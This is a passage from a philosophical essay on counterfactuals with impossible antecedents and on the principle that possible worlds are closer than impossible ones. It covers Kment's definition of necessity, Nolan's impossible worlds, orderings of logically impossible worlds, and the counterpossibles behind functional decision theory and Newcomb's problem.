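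Vander Laan describes another way SIC could fail. In some conversations, people refuse to entertain a possible supposition. Someone might say, "If the earth reversed its rotation, pigs would fly," to dismiss the idea that it could. Suppose that in such a conversation every counterfactual with this antecedent is true. Then the closest world where the earth reverses its rotation must be the explosion world, where everything is true. If any other world where the earth reverses its rotation were at least as close, some proposition P would not be true there, and "if the earth reversed its rotation, P would be true" would be false. So an impossible world would be closer than some possible ones.

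Vander Laan mildly prefers a weaker claim, that if the earth reversed its rotation, anything *might* be true. This is true if all worlds where the earth reverses its rotation are equally and maximally distant. Such a tie between possible and impossible worlds violates SIC, but not LSIC. Neither version seems as strong as the computer example, because a speaker who mentions flying pigs may just be refusing to discuss the matter.

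SIC also has defenders. In *Counterpossible Conditionals*, a chapter of their *Impossible Worlds*, Francesco Berto and Mark Jago adopt it as one of the principles that determine how their theory applies, and they defend non-vacuism against several of Williamson's objections. French thinks similar reasoning can answer all the examples above from Nolan's 1997 paper, as well as Vander Laan's, and concentrates instead on the positive argument that SIC explains why ordinary counterfactual inferences are good. That argument gives us a reason to want SIC to hold in most conversations, but it does not show that the instructor said something false.

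### Necessity as a degree of closeness

The arguments so far treat SIC as a claim about two independent things, possibility and closeness. But Boris Kment defines possibility in terms of closeness.

Kment starts from ordinary talk about how easily things could have been different. A team could easily have won if it would have won with the goalkeeper standing an inch to one side. If a slightly stronger earthquake would have destroyed one house, but only a much stronger one would have destroyed another, the first house could more easily have been destroyed. How easily a proposition could have been true depends on how close to the actual world the closest worlds where it is true are. Kment proposes that metaphysical necessity lies further along the same scale, so that a proposition is metaphysically necessary if it is true at every world within a certain distance of the actual world. The definition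 isn't circular, because Kment includes impossible worlds and defines a world without mentioning possibility.

To say which distance matters, Kment specifies what counts most toward closeness. In the 2006 paper, Kment gives the most weight to mathematical truths and truths about the natures of things, such as that propane is C₃H₈. The truths about natures are restricted to cases where the things in question exist. Consistent worlds where all of these truths hold are closer than all other worlds. In the later *Précis of Modality and Explanatory Reasoning*, Kment instead appeals to metaphysical laws, which govern how less fundamental facts depend on more fundamental ones. One such law says that all and only atoms with atomic number 79 are gold atoms. Worlds that have the same metaphysical laws as ours and conform to them perfectly are closer than all others. Similarity in the laws of nature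 comes next, and similarity in history counts for less.

SIC follows from the 2006 definition, at least for closeness to the actual world:

1. Let S be the sphere of consistent worlds where all the truths of mathematics and about natures hold. By definition, a proposition is necessary if and only if it is true throughout S.
2. A world is possible if and only if what is true there is consistent with all the necessary truths.
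3. Every world in S is possible, because it is consistent and all the necessary truths are true there.
4. Every world outside S is either inconsistent or violates a truth of mathematics or about natures. That truth holds throughout S, so it is necessary, and the world is impossible.
5. S therefore contains all the possible worlds and no impossible ones. Since S is a sphere, every possible world is closer than any impossible world.

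The fourth step relies on Kment's choice of sphere. If we knew only that the necessary truths were those that held throughout some sphere, they might all hold at some world outside it too.

Kment also argues for the definition starting from counterfactuals. It seems natural that a necessary truth would have been true no matter what. More precisely, a proposition is necessary if and only if it is true and would still have been true no matter which possible proposition had been true. In *Replies to Sullivan and Lange*, Kment calls this principle largely uncontroversial. It implies the formula that French matches with SIC: if A is possible and B is necessary, then B would be true if A were. But the examples from Nolan and Vander Laan are apparent exceptions to this formula, so anyone persuaded by them will not accept the principle as it stands.

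### Whether the definition explains SIC

Kment reports that many philosophers agree that possible worlds are closer than impossible ones, but think they are closer *because* they are possible, which reverses Kment's explanation. Kment replies in an imaginary dialogue that if worlds with a higher degree of possibility are always closer, and closer worlds always have a higher degree of possibility, then a theory of counterfactuals needs only one of these orderings. "Closeness" just means whatever relation orders the worlds in the correct theory of counterfactuals, so if degree of possibility orders them, closeness and degree of possibility are the same relation.

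This is a reasonable answer to the objectors, but it limits how far the definition can support SIC. If the correct theory of counterfactuals determines what closeness is, we can't make possible worlds closer by stipulation. If the instructor's remark about the program were true by our ordinary standards, the ordering behind ordinary counterfactuals would put an impossible world closer than some possible ones. Kment's rule would then describe some other ordering, and the definition of necessity would fail along with SIC.

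The definition does block some objections. Marc Lange raised one that supposes that a metaphysical law is not a law. If it were not a law that all and only atoms with atomic number 79 are gold atoms, we could not assume that the generalization would still be true. So if it could have failed to be a law, a possible supposition would undermine a necessary truth. Kment replies that the supposition is impossible, because the worlds that determine what is necessary must have our metaphysical laws as laws, as well as conform to them. Kment allows exceptions for laws about things that might not have existed, but argues that they do no harm. On this view, Lange's example is a counterpossible. The same reply won't work for Vander Laan's example, since a faulty computer could certainly execute a print command.

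Kment does more to explain SIC by describing what counterfactuals are for. According to the *Précis*, we use them to test explanations, much as scientists use controlled experiments. To find out whether a spark caused a fire, we can imagine the situation without the spark but with the same fuel, oxygen and laws of nature, and ask whether there would still have been a fire. If we let the laws change as well, we could learn nothing about the spark from the absence of a fire. Metaphysical laws also help to explain what happens, so we should keep them the same too, unless the supposition prevents this.

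This gives a standard of closeness that satisfies SIC a purpose that does not depend on the definition of necessity. It also suggests where exceptions might occur. The instructor wants to show that a line of code has no use, not to find the cause of anything, so it makes sense to assume that the program works and ignore malfunctions.

### A fixed boundary and shifting standards

Vander Laan's standards of closeness change from one conversation to the next, but what is metaphysically necessary does not. Kment deals with this by using only a default standard to define necessity. Suppose that Frank lives on the tenth floor with nothing outside to break a fall. We would judge that if he jumped from the window, he would get hurt. Frank might object that he is sensible and would jump only if there were a safety net, so he would be fine. We may come to agree, but only because Frank has changed which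 worlds we treat as closest. Kment takes the first judgment to follow the default standard, since we make it without any special preparation.

SIC can therefore hold for the default standard even if it fails for others. This seems to fit the computer example. Without any background, most people who know what a Gödel sentence is would probably say that if a computer announced that it had proved its Gödel sentence, something would have gone wrong with the computer. The instructor's remark sounds right because the conversation is about what the command is for. This version of SIC is also compatible with Nolan's view that the condition describes a habit with exceptions.

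But this means giving up SIC as a law for all counterfactuals. If some legitimate standard of closeness violates SIC, then the formula that expresses it is not valid in every conversation, and neither are the inferences that depend on it. French's translation still works wherever speakers use standards that satisfy SIC. Before relying on the translation, we need to know that they are using such standards and that the antecedents are possible.

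### Skipping breakfast in a deterministic world

A more recent proposal by Nolan, in *Causal Counterfactuals and Impossible Worlds* (2017), threatens even this restricted version of SIC. Nolan considers everyday counterfactuals such as "if I had skipped breakfast, I would have had more to eat at lunch", and asks what else would have to be different at the closest worlds where the speaker skips breakfast.

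Nolan requires, among other things, that these worlds share our past until about the time of the antecedent and obey our laws of nature. If determinism is true, the past and the laws together settle everything that happens later, so no possible world meets both requirements and has the speaker skip breakfast. Lewis gave up the second requirement and allowed a small "miracle", an event that breaks our laws, shortly before breakfast time. Nolan finds this implausible, since we do not ordinarily think that leaving a chip uneaten would have taken a miracle, and nobody tries to change the amount of petrol in a car by changing the laws of nature.

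Nolan proposes to keep both requirements by using impossible worlds. If determinism is true, a world that meets them in which the speaker skips breakfast must be impossible. If it is also the closest world where the speaker skips breakfast, SIC fails for an ordinary antecedent.

This sounds as though skipping breakfast would have made something impossible happen. Nolan's distinction between what is true *about* an impossible world and what is true *according to* it helps here. For example, a set of propositions may contain the claim that roses are red, the negation of that claim, and the claim that there are no true contradictions. The set is contradictory, but according to it there are no contradictions. Similarly, a world where the speaker skips breakfast can be inconsistent even if it is not true according to that world that anything impossible happens.

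The proposal still gives up the guarantee SIC provides. Without SIC, we would need some other reason to think the inconsistency does not affect what happens at lunch. Nolan admits that the proposal has drawbacks and is not sure it is the best solution.

Kment cannot treat this example as a special context, because the default standard is meant for everyday counterfactuals like this one. In *Replies to Sullivan and Lange*, Kment follows Lewis in holding that, under determinism, the closest worlds usually differ from ours through a small violation of our laws just before the time of the antecedent. But Kment also thinks that a law of nature can have a few exceptions and still be a law. The closest worlds can then have the same laws as ours without conforming to them perfectly, and they can all be possible. This satisfies part of what Nolan asks for, but skipping breakfast would still require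 a small violation of our laws.

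## Counterfactuals about logic and mathematics

A logical counterfactual has an antecedent that contradicts a truth of logic or mathematics, such as "if Hobbes had squared the circle". Such an antecedent holds only at impossible worlds, so the counterfactual's truth depends on the order among those worlds, which SIC does not fix. In the earlier four-world model, world d, where Hobbes secretly squares the circle and the sick children do not care, is at distance 3. Now add another impossible world, e, where Hobbes squares the circle and the children do care. If e is at distance 4, d is closer, so the children would not have cared if Hobbes had squared the circle. If e is at distance 2½, they would have. SIC holds in both cases because e is farther away than every possible world.

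### Nolan's reliance on judgment

Nolan leaves the ordering of worlds to our judgments of relevant similarity. For example, he thinks the doctrine that everything belongs to a kind that determines its essence is necessarily false, but he does not think that two plus two would equal five if the doctrine were true. A world where the doctrine holds and arithmetic stays the same is more like ours than one where the doctrine holds and arithmetic differs. Nolan admits that it would be hard to prove this to a skeptic.

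Some of these judgments are quite precise. Logicians know the theorems of intuitionistic logic, so they can say which laws would hold if it were correct. Ordinary facts, such as the price of eggs, would probably be much the same. It is less clear how much of classical mathematics would still hold, and Nolan expects that some questions of this kind have no determinate answer.

Nolan doubts that general principles can replace judgment here, because almost every principle fails for some strange enough antecedent. Even the principle of identity, A □→ A, is questionable. If nothing were true, presumably "nothing is true" would not be true either. Nolan keeps identity but mentions this case as a reason someone might give it up.

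Ordinary reasoning also relies on patterns that are not strictly valid. Suppose a person will carry an umbrella if it rains, and they won't lose the umbrella if they carry it. We may infer that they won't lose it if it rains. This pattern has exceptions even on the standard theory, but we use it when we can see that rain makes no difference to the second conditional. Nolan thinks we reason about impossible suppositions in the same way. That seems to describe our reasoning correctly, but it gives us nothing to appeal to when two people judge the similarities differently.

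### Counting conflicts with the facts

Williamson and his critics disagree in this way about a sum. Suppose someone is asked to add 5 and 7 and answers "11". It seems that if 5 + 7 were 13, the answer would still be wrong. Williamson objects that if 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and after eleven more such steps, 0 would be 1. A person with 0 right answers would then have 1 right answer, so the answer would be right as well as wrong.

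Brogaard and Salerno (2013) reply in *Remarks on counterpossibles* that these steps assume closure. They describe a world where 5 + 7 is 13 but the number of right answers is still 0 and not 1. Williamson's argument works only if the worlds where 0 is 1 are closer than this one, but those worlds seem farther away because they conflict with more of the facts that matter in the conversation.

Brogaard and Salerno try to turn this idea into a rule. They treat a world as a maximal set of sentences, meaning that for every sentence, the set contains that sentence, its negation, or both. The simplest rule would measure a world's closeness by how many actual truths it contains. In one world where water is not H₂O, water is some other substance, XYZ. In another, water both is and is not H₂O. The second world contains more truths, so the rule implies that if water had not been H₂O, it would have been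 H₂O. Penalizing contradictions helps with this case but not with others. A world where water is a monkey may contain no more falsehoods than a world where it is XYZ, in which case the rule makes it false that if water had not been H₂O, it would still not have been a monkey.

Their final rule has two stages. The closer of two impossible worlds is the one with fewer sentences that contradict the relevant background facts. If they tie, the closer world is the one that preserves more a priori implications, such as the implication from "intuitionistic logic is correct" to "excluded middle is not valid without restriction".

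Baras, in *How Close Are Impossible Worlds?*, proves that this rule still gives a bad result:

1. Take one of the closest worlds where water is not H₂O.
2. Add the sentence "water is H₂O" to it.
3. The added sentence is actually true, so it contradicts no background fact.
4. All the original sentences are still there, so no a priori implication is lost.
5. The enlarged world is therefore at least as close as the original, and so is also among the closest.

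It follows that if water had not been H₂O, it *might* have been H₂O, which seems false.

Baras considers a repair that counts the sentences in a world that contradict an a priori implication of another sentence in it. But a world with one such conflict has infinitely many. Suppose a world contains q and a sentence that implies not-q. Every sentence formed by putting more negations in front of q contradicts either q or not-q, and a maximal world contains infinitely many of these sentences. The repaired rule can therefore distinguish worlds without conflicts from worlds with them, but it cannot rank a small contradiction ahead of a large one. Non-vacuists need that ranking for cases like the electron in a distant galaxy, where the contradiction is supposed to stay in one place.

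Whether a counterfactual comes out true then depends mostly on which background facts we choose, and Brogaard and Salerno give no test for choosing them. If we include the children's indifference, the Hobbes counterfactual comes out true. If another example causes trouble, we can choose different facts. Baras points out that this makes the account hard to refute but also keeps it from making substantial predictions.

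### Worlds that obey other logics

Bjerring, in *On Counterpossibles*, argues that if all worlds are maximal, no ordering of them will give the right results. Consider this counterfactual, which should be true because intuitionistic logic has the usual rules for "and":

If intuitionistic logic were correct and "A and B" were true, then A would be true and B would be true.

Bjerring takes the relevant worlds to be classically inconsistent and proves that every maximal inconsistent world contains a sentence and its negation, a conjunction and the negation of one of its conjuncts, or two sentences and the negation of their conjunction. All three combinations are also inconsistent in intuitionistic logic.

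Suppose that a single world is closest, and that it contains both C and not-C. Then it wrongly comes out true that if intuitionistic logic were correct and "A and B" were true, C and not-C would both be true. If instead several worlds tie for closest, each with a different conflict, this result no longer follows, because no particular conflict occurs in all of them. But the counterfactual with the same antecedent that says C and not-C would *not* both be true should be true, and it comes out false because they are both true at one of the closest worlds. The same happens with the other kinds of conflict.

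The argument affects Vander Laan as well as Brogaard and Salerno, since they all use maximal worlds. Nolan avoids it by allowing worlds where neither a sentence nor its negation is true. One could object that a consistent world might simply contain the sentence "intuitionistic logic is correct". Bjerring answers with a comparison to laws of nature. When we ask what would happen if a law failed, we consider a world where things behave differently, not one just like ours that contains the sentence "the law is false".

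Bjerring himself suggests sorting worlds by the logic they obey. Each world contains everything that follows from its sentences in some logic. SIC ranks the classically possible worlds closest. When the antecedent presupposes that a certain logic is correct, a further condition ranks the worlds that obey that logic ahead of those that obey any other non-classical logic. So if intuitionistic logic were correct, its laws would hold. Contradictions would not be true. In intuitionistic logic a contradiction entails everything, so the only intuitionistic world that contains one is the very remote explosion world.

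This goes well beyond SIC, but it helps only when the antecedent specifies a logic. "If classical logic were not correct" does not specify which logic would replace it, and "if Hobbes had squared the circle" does not mention logic. The ranking also changes with the antecedent, so a single system of spheres cannot represent it.

Rasmussen (2016), in *Counterpossibles and the nature of impossible worlds*, thinks Bjerring's restriction on worlds is too strict and would instead allow any inconsistent set of sentences, maximal or not. One such set might contain both "paraconsistent logic is correct" and "explosion is valid". Rasmussen replies that such worlds cause no problems if the ordering keeps them far away. This is true, but it means that the account again relies on the ordering to deal with them.

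### Gold with atomic number 50

Another approach is to count every counterfactual with a logically impossible antecedent as false, without extending this to other counterpossibles. Baras reports that Kment does this in his 2014 book, *Modality and Explanatory Reasoning*. This approach removes the need to rank worlds for such antecedents, but it makes even "if it were raining and not raining, it would be raining" false.

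Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, in effect apply SIC twice. They divide worlds into those that are metaphysically possible, those that are metaphysically impossible but obey classical logic, and those that break classical logic. Instead of measuring distances, they use a function that selects the worlds relevant to each antecedent, with two restrictions:

- If the antecedent is metaphysically possible, all the selected worlds are metaphysically possible.
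- If the antecedent is logically possible, all the selected worlds obey classical logic.

Their example is "if gold had atomic number 50, gold would still be a metal". Gold necessarily has atomic number 79, so the antecedent is impossible, but it does not contradict classical logic. The original SIC allows the closest worlds where gold has atomic number 50 to be logically chaotic. The second restriction rules this out and makes closure valid for the example. Suppose we accept that if gold had atomic number 50, everything with atomic number 50 would be a metal. By identity, gold would have atomic number 50, so by closure it would be a metal.

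However, the restriction does not settle whether to accept the premise. Huang and Wen show that metaphysically necessary truths may fail at the selected worlds. So even if gold is necessarily a metal, we still need a judgment about similarity to conclude that it would still be a metal if it had 50 protons.

Their system helps less with mathematics. They class squaring the circle as logically impossible, and they impose no order on the worlds that break classical logic. Their basic system allows the function to select no world for such an antecedent, in which case the counterfactual is vacuously true. An extended system requires at least one selected world. The counterfactual "if Hobbes had squared the circle, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured" can then be false, but it need not be, since the function could still select only worlds where the children are cured.

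One might instead treat Hobbes's success as geometrically impossible but consistent with the laws of logic. The second restriction would then preserve classical logic at the selected worlds. Bjerring leaves open whether mathematical impossibilities can be handled without logically impossible worlds. But even if they can, SIC and its second application would not determine what the children felt.

### Newcomb's problem for an algorithm

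The same gap affects decision theory. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) proposes that agents should consider what would happen if their decision procedure had a different output. But a deterministic algorithm's output for a given input is a mathematical fact, like the sum of 5 and 7, so a counterfactual in which it returns a different output is a counterpossible.

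In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent box that holds $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. Suppose the agent is a robot controlled by a deterministic algorithm, and the predictor works by running an exact copy of that algorithm. The algorithm in fact returns "two boxes", so the opaque box is empty and the robot gets $1,000.

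What would the robot have got by taking one box? The payoffs below come from applying SIC to this setup, not from the decision-theoretic literature.

| Supposition | Output of the predictor's copy | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's arm takes only one box | "two boxes" | $0 |
| The algorithm returns "one box", and so does the copy | "one box" | $1,000,000 |
| The algorithm returns "one box", but the copy does not | "two boxes" | $0 |

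The supposition about the arm is possible, since a fault could make the arm disobey the algorithm. By SIC, the closest worlds where this happens are possible worlds, and the algorithm still returns "two boxes" in all of them. If these worlds also share our past, the predictor's copy has worked properly and the opaque box is empty.

The supposition about the output is impossible, and SIC does not favor either of the last two rows. If the copy's output changes too, every run of the algorithm still gives the same answer, but the predictor must have filled the box earlier, so the past is different. If the copy's output stays the same, the past does too, but one computation gives two answers to the same input. Nolan's later proposal about skipping breakfast, which keeps the past the same until about the time of the antecedent, would favor the second option if we applied it here.

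*Functional Decision Theory* takes the first option. When its agents imagine a different output, they also imagine changes in everything that depends on that output, including the prediction. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) describes the main decision theories as different ways of building hypothetical worlds. On its account, causal decision theory, which evaluates acts by their effects, changes the actual world least. Evidential decision theory, which treats acts as evidence, changes it most, and functional decision theory falls in between. On this view, the theories disagree partly about which worlds to consider, and SIC settles that only when the supposition is possible.

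Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty with counterpossibles "technical rather than philosophical". They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about claims that may turn out to be contradictory, such as the denial of a conjecture. This comparison fits an agent that has not yet worked out its own output, but it fits less well once we know that the algorithm returns "two boxes" and ask what would have happened otherwise. They also say that their agents need to answer only narrow questions, such as how a prediction would change if the algorithm's output did, but the answer to that question makes the difference between $1,000,000 and $0.

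*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) had stated the problem more cautiously. It asked which laws of logic fail when we suppose a false output, and how that failure affects other logical statements. It also doubted whether these questions were meaningful, and noted that there was no satisfactory theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty yet.

### An exact order that violates SIC

Fourny (2018), in *Kripke Semantics of the Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium*, does give an exact rule for a related problem, but it conflicts with SIC. Fourny studies games between perfect predictors, who are rational and know each other's strategies at every possible world. Take a prisoner's dilemma where both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other player with 0. Fourny's method eliminates outcomes in rounds:

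1. A player can guarantee at least 1 by defecting. This rules out the outcomes where someone gets 0, so either both players cooperate or both defect.
2. Given what is left, if one player were to defect, the other would defect as well. Defecting would yield 1 and cooperating 2, so only mutual cooperation survives.

Fourny assigns worlds to levels according to how much of this reasoning the players have done. Mutual defection is possible at the first level but not at the second. From a third-level world, we evaluate "if this player defected" at the second level, where every world with a defector is impossible. Fourny ranks possible worlds as closer than impossible ones only within a level. The impossible second-level world where this player defects is closer than the possible first-level worlds where both players defect, so both SIC and LSIC fail.

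Fourny's rule gives definite answers because the rules of the game and the assumption of perfect prediction determine the levels. We have no similar way to assign levels to the worlds where Hobbes squares the circle.
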